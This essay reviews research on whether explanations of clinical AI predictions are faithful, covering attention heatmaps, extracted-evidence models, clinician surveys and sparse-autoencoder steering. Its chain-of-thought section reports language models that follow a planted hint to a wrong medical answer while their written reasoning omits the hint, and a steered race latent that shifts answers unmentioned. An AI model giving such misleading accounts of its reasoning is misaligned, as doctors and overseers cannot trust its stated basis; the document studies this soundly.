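Heatmaps can change even without an adversary. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values, and the attention weights varied widely among patients without diabetes. They took this as a reason to be less impressed by Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights. In their joint talk, Jain and Wiegreffe note that high variation between random starts can also be read as evidence against using attention for faithful explanation. Such variation would trouble a hospital that treated the heatmap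 as information about the patient, since retraining the model could change the highlighted reasons but not the prediction. In *When Attention Fails*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) ran a much larger test of this kind, using 1,000 randomly initialised variants of an attention network for clinical time series, and warn of pitfalls in interpreting such models through attention.

For their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter transferred the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately and cannot use context. This network performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, which suggests that the BiLSTM's weights emphasize informative words. With the adversary's weights, it performed much worse on diabetes, scoring 0.503. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that learned attention captures something meaningful about how words relate to the outcome, and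 that adversarial attention mostly does not.

The diabetes result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the weights came from the more distant adversary, whose own F1 was only 0.690, rather than the one that had matched the original's accuracy. For anaemia, the adversary used in this test kept its accuracy, at 0.938 with a JSD of 0.576, and its weights worked as well as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter call this an outlier. They suggest that a few indicative words are hard for any accurate adversary to avoid, and that this adversary had also stayed closer to the original than those for other tasks. Their film-review result supports them better. An adversary there scored 0.905 itself, but the simpler network scored only 0.700 with that adversary's weights, compared with 0.905 with the original weights.

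This test also measures whether the weights are useful to a simpler network, which is different from faithfulness. In the invented template example, a high weight on "respiratory failure" could help the simpler network predict death even though the original prediction depended on the headings.

### Patients predicted to have diabetes

Both papers report an exception for patients predicted to have diabetes, where attention behaves more as an explanation should. When Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights for these patients, their network's output changed considerably, and their search for different weights that preserved the prediction found only ones close to the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter also had difficulty training adversarial models to move attention on these patients without changing the predictions.

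Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are near-certain signs of diabetes. The hidden vectors for those words would have high scores and the rest low ones, so moving weight away from those words would remove the evidence for diabetes. In a summary without such words, most vectors push the output towards "no diabetes", so the weight can go almost anywhere with little effect on the prediction. The heatmap still highlights something because the weights must sum to one. It can't show that the absence of any sign of diabetes led the network to predict "no".

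About 80% of the diabetes test cases are negative, so an average over all patients, such as the adversary's JSD of 0.409, mostly describes the people whose predictions depend least on where attention puts its weight. The correlation between attention and gradients doesn't show this difference between the classes either, since τ is 0.40 for the positive class and 0.42 for the negative one. If attention matters much more to one group's predictions but τ is nearly the same for both, then τ over a whole summary is a poor guide to whether a heatmap identifies the decisive words.

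The exception may not extend far beyond diagnoses that doctors have already written down. Phenotyping involves many such diagnoses, and log-odds attention hurt performance most on that task at test time. Predicting readmission is more likely to depend on many weak signs spread through the notes. Jain and Wiegreffe now agree that attention in networks like the BiLSTM can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, depending on the model and the dataset.

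### Whether clinicians need a faithful explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that if an explanation only has to be plausible, the existence of other heatmaps does not refute it. Researchers should then ask people to judge the explanations, which Jain and Wallace had not done. Jain acknowledged in a blog post that the original paper had assumed faithfulness was necessary without making this clear enough. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept much of this assumption for medicine, though. In a later article for general readers, they write that physicians who use decision support need to understand which patient characteristics a prediction is based on, and that plausible explanations reveal little about this.

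Earlier, in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) built a convolutional network that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to MIMIC-III discharge summaries, using separate attention weights for each code. For 100 predicted codes, a physician read snippets selected by four methods, without being told which method had selected them, and marked those that adequately explained the code. The snippets selected by attention were informative in 46 cases and highly informative in 22, compared with 41 and 18 for logistic regression and 36 and 13 for a convolutional network without attention.

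The fourth method, which picked the phrase most similar to the code's official description, did about as well as attention, with 48 informative snippets and 20 highly informative ones. Mullenbach and colleagues note that it had an unfair advantage because they left out cases where it found no match, about 12% of the test set. But this method does not use the network, so its snippets cannot show why the network predicted a code. The physician's ratings therefore support attention as a way to find relevant text, but they do not show that it is faithful. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) nevertheless describes a variant of the network as an attempt to produce faithful explanations. According to *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve* (2024), most studies of explainable medical coding use attention weights without comparing them to other methods.

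For medical coding, a plausible snippet may be all the user needs, because a reviewer can read it to check whether the code is right. But no passage in the notes can settle whether a forecast of death will come true, so readers need to know what the forecast is based on to decide how far to trust it.

Lovelace and colleagues relied on their own reading of the highlights, and one of their examples shows the limits of a sensible heatmap. Their network predicted a high risk of death in hospital for a patient whose notes contained "cmo", short for "comfort measures only". Under this plan, doctors treat only discomfort and allow the patient to die naturally. The highlighted phrase makes medical sense, and the network may well have depended on it. But the patient's doctors had made that decision themselves, so they learned nothing new from the prediction. Lovelace and colleagues call it an obvious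 case.

A faithful explanation would still be valuable, though more to the model's developers than to the doctors. If the developers knew that the network relied on such decisions, they could remove patients receiving only comfort care from the test set and measure how well the network predicts deaths that the staff did not already expect. They could not learn from a merely plausible heatmap whether this was necessary.

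Feng, Shaib and Rudzicz (2020), in *Explainable Clinical Decision Support from Text*, accept plausible rationales for practical use, even if attention does not fully represent how the model works. Their network predicts sepsis and death in intensive care, and places attention weights on whole sentences. For 255 patients, a physician read the highlighted sentences one at a time and predicted whether the patient would die. The physician reached a conclusion in 98.5% of cases and was right in 82.7% of those, after reading about four sentences on average. Accuracy was 96.3% for survivors but 69.2% for patients who died. The physician said that a condition that looks serious in one sentence can mean something quite different alongside the patient's other conditions.

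This is better evidence of usefulness than a rating of how sensible the highlights look, because the physician had to use them. But Feng and colleagues did not compare the highlighted sentences with randomly chosen ones or with the full notes, so we don't know how much attention helped. They also included only patients whose outcomes the network had predicted correctly. A clinician most needs help when the network is wrong, and convincing sentences could then make the mistake harder to notice.

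In a second experiment, the physician rated whether the highlighted sentences helped to explain the predictions. For patients whom the network correctly predicted would develop sepsis, 41.8% of the sentences counted as helpful. For those it correctly predicted would not, 95% did, but the rules for these patients classed sentences irrelevant to sepsis as helpful. As with diabetes, highlighted text is a poor way to explain a prediction that depends on something being absent.

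## Later explanations of clinical predictions: extracted evidence, written reasoning and model internals

### Attention heatmaps over chest X-rays

In *That's the Wrong Lung!* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2022), Wallace's group tested attention on chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, where a reader can easily see whether a heatmap is in the right place. They studied GLoRIA, a network that learns from such pairs. GLoRIA divides the image into a grid and, for each word of a sentence, assigns an attention weight to each region. Averaging these weights over the words produces a heatmap, which a doctor would naturally take to show the part of the image that the sentence describes.

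The researchers compared the heatmaps with boxes marking the body parts mentioned in each sentence. AUC here is the probability that a random pixel inside the boxes has more attention than a random pixel outside them. GLoRIA's AUC was 0.69, but a network can score well above 0.5 by highlighting the lungs regardless of the sentence, because they fill much of a chest X-ray.

McInerney and colleagues therefore changed the sentences and kept the boxes the same. If "small right pleural effusion" becomes "small left pleural effusion", the heatmap should move to the other lung and overlap much less with the original box. For sentences about one lung, this swap hardly changed the AUC. Substituting a random sentence from another report also barely changed it. The AUC fell clearly only when the researchers used boxes from a different X-ray, which suggests that the heatmap depended mostly on the image,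 not the text.

GLoRIA did use the text when it compared summaries of the whole image and the whole sentence. Given an X-ray, it scored the true sentence above a random one 70% of the time this way, but only 55% of the time, close to chance, when it compared the word and region vectors behind the heatmap. A doctor would therefore be wrong to take the heatmap as showing how the network used the sentence.

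The heatmaps were not very plausible either. A single radiologist rated 50 examples on scales from 1 to 5, giving the heatmaps 3.1 for covering the relevant region, 1.8 for avoiding irrelevant ones and 1.7 for intuitiveness.

Two changes helped. McInerney and colleagues retrained the network with an option to attend to no part of the image, since many report sentences don't refer to a specific location. The radiologist found this version the most intuitive of the retrained ones. Another version learned from 30 examples with marked regions, which raised its AUC from 0.56 to 0.64 and made it the most sensitive to swapping left and right. That sensitivity suggests that training on human marks did more than make the heatmaps look right.

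### Evidence extracted from the record

Wallace's group also built a model whose explanation is part of the calculation. In 2024, McInerney, Dickinson and colleagues, in *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*, predicted whether intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III would receive a diagnosis of cancer, pneumonia or pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs). A language model, FLAN-T5, first reads each note and answers whether it contains evidence of a condition or a risk factor. If the answer is yes, it writes a short snippet of evidence. ClinicalBERT then turns each snippet e_j into a vector f(e_j), and the predicted risk of condition i is

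p_i = σ(b_i + (1/E) Σ_j w_i · f(e_j))

where E is the number of snippets, w_i is a learned vector for the condition and b_i is the log odds of the condition among the training patients. Models of this kind usually add up the contributions. This one averages them, because the number of snippets varies widely between patients.

Suppose 20% of patients have pneumonia, so b_i is −1.39, and three snippets have scores of 3.0, 0.6 and −0.6. They contribute 1.0, 0.2 and −0.2 to the log odds, raising the predicted risk to 40%. These contributions are faithful by construction because they add up exactly to the change in the log odds, and each snippet's vector contains information only from that snippet. ClinicalBERT, unlike a BiLSTM, processes each snippet separately.

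The figure that clinicians saw beside each snippet was the risk that the model would predict if that snippet were the only evidence. In this example, it is 83% for the first snippet. McInerney and colleagues noticed that these figures looked inflated and asked the clinicians to judge mainly whether each snippet moved the risk in the right direction.

The guarantee doesn't cover the extraction step. The formula cannot show why FLAN-T5 found evidence in one note and none in another, and the explanation cannot include evidence that FLAN-T5 missed. ClinicalBERT also receives the question that produced the snippet, such as "pneumonia", so some of a snippet's contribution may come from the question rather than the evidence.

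FLAN-T5 can also write things that are untrue of the patient. Of 108 snippets, 42 were not copied from a note. A clinician checked these 42 and judged five to be wholly or partly invented. In one, FLAN-T5 had turned a note to rule out sepsis into a history of sepsis. Such an explanation is still faithful, because the false statement affected the prediction. Clinicians had already rated three of the five invented snippets as useful.

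To test whether the evidence helped, four clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, reviewed the records of 24 patients. They spent about three minutes on each record, estimated the likelihood of each condition, and then looked at the evidence one snippet at a time. They rated 37.8% of the snippets as useful or very useful when the system ranked them by their effect on the prediction. The figure was 24.2% when it ranked the same kind of snippets by FLAN-T5's confidence, and 25.6% when it used original sentences from the notes. Each figure is based on only 53 to 56 snippets, so a difference of 12 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 17 points.

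The evidence changed a clinician's estimate in seven of 58 reviews. In two of the seven, the clinician raised the likelihood of a condition that later notes recorded, but both cases came from the version that ranked snippets by FLAN-T5's confidence. In the other five, the clinician changed the estimate for a condition that was not among the patient's recorded outcomes. One clinician moved cancer from "unlikely" to "very likely" after seeing a mention of basal cell skin cancer. That was not necessarily a mistake, since the recorded outcomes included only those FLAN-T5 had found in later notes. The study does not show that extracted evidence leads to better diagnoses.

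The additive structure barely reduced accuracy. On original sentences the model had an AUC of 0.795, compared with 0.796 for a conventional network that read the notes as continuous text. The AUC fell to 0.733 when the model used FLAN-T5's extracted snippets, so the version whose evidence clinicians found most useful was less accurate than the version that used the notes directly.

*Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) introduced CALM, a more recent additive model in which a language model scores each whole section of a note separately and the prediction depends on the average score. Compared with the same language models trained conventionally, CALM had a PR AUC that was 0.02 and 0.03 lower on two versions of a task predicting death in hospital, and about the same on a task predicting death within 30 days of discharge.

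CALM's contributions are exact, but a section's score does not show which sentence in it mattered. The contributions can still reveal odd behaviour that an engineer could investigate. The allergies section was one of the two most influential in predicting death in hospital, which few clinicians would expect. In a version that used short answers extracted from the notes, "Room air" and "Room air (RA)" received different risk scores although they mean the same thing. K and colleagues warn that a contribution is not a medical cause. For example, a drug may raise the predicted risk because doctors give it to very sick patients, even if it protects them.

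### Which explanations clinicians prefer

In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang (2025) asked 32 American clinicians to compare four ways of explaining predictions of in-hospital death. About 78% were nurses or nurse practitioners, and 9% were physicians. The UmlsBERT network made the predictions from MIMIC-III admission notes.

One method highlighted the words with the most attention. Another, LIME, removed words from the note, fitted a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction, and highlighted the words that mattered most in that model. A third showed similar patients from the training data. In the fourth, the language model GPT-4 received the note and the prediction, and wrote three reasons for the predicted outcome and three against it.

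Each participant saw one example of each method, rated each example on how understandable, reasonable and useful it was, and then ranked the methods. Fifteen preferred GPT-4's reasons and 12 preferred LIME. Nobody ranked attention first, and 21 participants complained that its highlights had little to do with the outcome. Highlighted words such as "of" and "with" distracted some participants.

The most popular explanation had the weakest connection to UmlsBERT, the model being explained. GPT-4 did not make the prediction and had no access to UmlsBERT's calculations, so it could only suggest why such a patient might live or die. Any match between its reasons and the basis for UmlsBERT's prediction would have been coincidental. Fifteen participants described the reasons as accurate, but Hou and Wang used that category for explanations that agreed with clinicians' own expectations, so it measured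 plausibility. They had also removed obviously incorrect or irrelevant information from the examples, so participants did not see the method's worst output.

The survey measured perceptions and preferences, not decisions. Eighteen participants agreed that GPT-4's reasons increased their confidence. But greater confidence helps patients only if it is higher when the prediction is right than when it is wrong, which Hou and Wang did not test.

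### When the predicting model writes its own reasons

A language model can also make the prediction itself and write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought. Unlike GPT-4 in the survey, such a model could in principle report what led to its own answer. The 2026 review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* calls the faithfulness of this reasoning the clearest gap in clinical evaluation.

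In the review's main example, *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. For each step of a model's written reasoning, they blanked out the corresponding information in the question and asked again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

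This doesn't prove that the other 90% were irrelevant. An exam question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model may use one of them and still reach the same answer without it. Average accuracy fell slightly for all three models when steps were removed. Afolabi and colleagues still conclude that removing steps corrected wrong answers more often than it made right ones wrong, but they compare the rate of corrections among wrong answers with the rate of errors among right ones, and ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to correct.

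Their test with hints is more convincing. They added a line to the question stating that a wrong option was correct. ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Without hints, the models had answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly, so the hint changed most of the answers. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, and the other two almost never did. A doctor reading an explanation that left out the hint would see medical arguments for a wrong answer and would not know what had prompted it.

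Researchers disagree about how much such an omission proves. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a rejoinder whose title includes the claim that a chain of thought "can be faithful without hint verbalization". As with attention, an incomplete explanation may still identify something the model used. But when a hint reverses the answer, an explanation that omits the hint leaves out the most important fact for deciding whether to trust that answer.

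*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) reports a different failure. When a question's clinical details changed, a model's chain of thought could still describe the original version, for example by repeating that a condition was "acute". Such reasoning can look medically sound even though it doesn't match the patient in the edited question.

### Looking for race inside the model

The 2026 review identified no clinical work that intervened on a model's internal representations or compared them with its written reasoning, although Wallace's group had already done both. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) used activation patching, which copies a language model's internal activity from a prompt such as "The patient is Male" into its processing of another text. They found that information about gender was concentrated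 in the middle layers and information about race was more dispersed. They also used the technique to study how each affected predictions of depression risk.

Hiba Ahsan, a doctoral student, and Wallace then turned to sparse autoencoders. A language model represents each token at each layer as a long vector x, whose individual entries rarely have a clear meaning. "The model, in some sense, understands what those numbers mean, but we don't," Wallace says in Northeastern University's *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the vector as a list of features z, called latents, and then tries to rebuild the original from them:

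z = f(Ax + a)

x̂ = Dz + d

Training adjusts A, a, D and d so that x̂ stays close to x while almost all the entries of z are zero. Each latent that remains active is then more likely to correspond to a recognisable concept. Researchers name a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the latent's direction, which is a column of D, to x while the model runs:

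x′ = x + s D_k

Here k identifies the latent and s sets the strength. The model's later layers then process x′ as if the text had activated that latent.

Ahsan and Wallace applied this to two versions of Google's Gemma-2 model and hospital notes from MIMIC, looking for latents that predicted a patient's recorded race. In each model, the most predictive latent responded to terms such as "African American", but also to words such as "incarceration", "gunshot" and "cocaine". In the smaller model, the latent's short description mentions only African-American ethnicity. That label is plausible but incomplete, and anyone who relied on it would miss the association with incarceration, gunshots and cocaine, which matters most.

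They then raised this latent while the models judged whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of patients judged at risk rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. None of the chains of thought gave race as a reason.

The experiment shows that something inside a model can change its answer without appearing in its written reasoning, but it is a less fair test of how faithful that reasoning usually is. The researchers changed the model's internal state, so the note contained no new statement about race that the chain of thought could cite. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to adversarial attention also applies, because the model might rarely reach the imposed state by itself. The latent also responds to words about crime and drugs, so raising it may have increased the predicted risk through those concepts as well as through race. The hint experiment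 avoids the problem of having nothing to cite, because the hint was in the text and the models could have mentioned it.

Ahsan and Wallace also tested whether controlling such latents could reduce bias. It helped in a simple task, where the models invented short descriptions of patients with a given condition. For more realistic tests, they changed only the patient's race in a case and compared the models' preference for "yes" over "no". The questions were about the risk of cocaine abuse, gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy) or uterine fibroids, and whether to offer pain medication. Race made a statistically significant difference in all five combinations of task and model that they report. For pain medication, the smaller model favoured Black patients, while the larger one favoured white patients.

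Setting the race latents to zero had little effect. It changed the models' preference for "yes" or "no" by at most 2.9%. The racial gap stayed the same in three of the five cases and narrowed in the other two, by 0.05 for fibroids (from 0.51) and by 0.03 for gestational hypertension (from 0.18). Instructing the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap significantly in four cases, although for cocaine abuse it overcorrected, making the model more inclined to say "yes" for white patients.

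These results limit what the belligerence experiment can explain. Raising a latent shows that it can affect an answer, while removing it shows whether an ordinary answer depends on it. In the realistic tasks, race affected the answers, but mostly not through the latents the researchers had identified. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that information about race may be spread across the model and mixed with clinical concepts. If so, an auditor would have to check whether a latent that appears medical also carries information about race, and removing such a latent could make the predictions worse.

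Ahsan told Northeastern University that greater visibility could help doctors spot biased behaviour and intervene. The experiments do not yet support that use on a ward, because a doctor who saw no active race latent could wrongly conclude that race had not affected the answer. Wallace was more cautious in the same article. He said that for safe use in health care "we probably need to improve the methods that we have for interpreting them".
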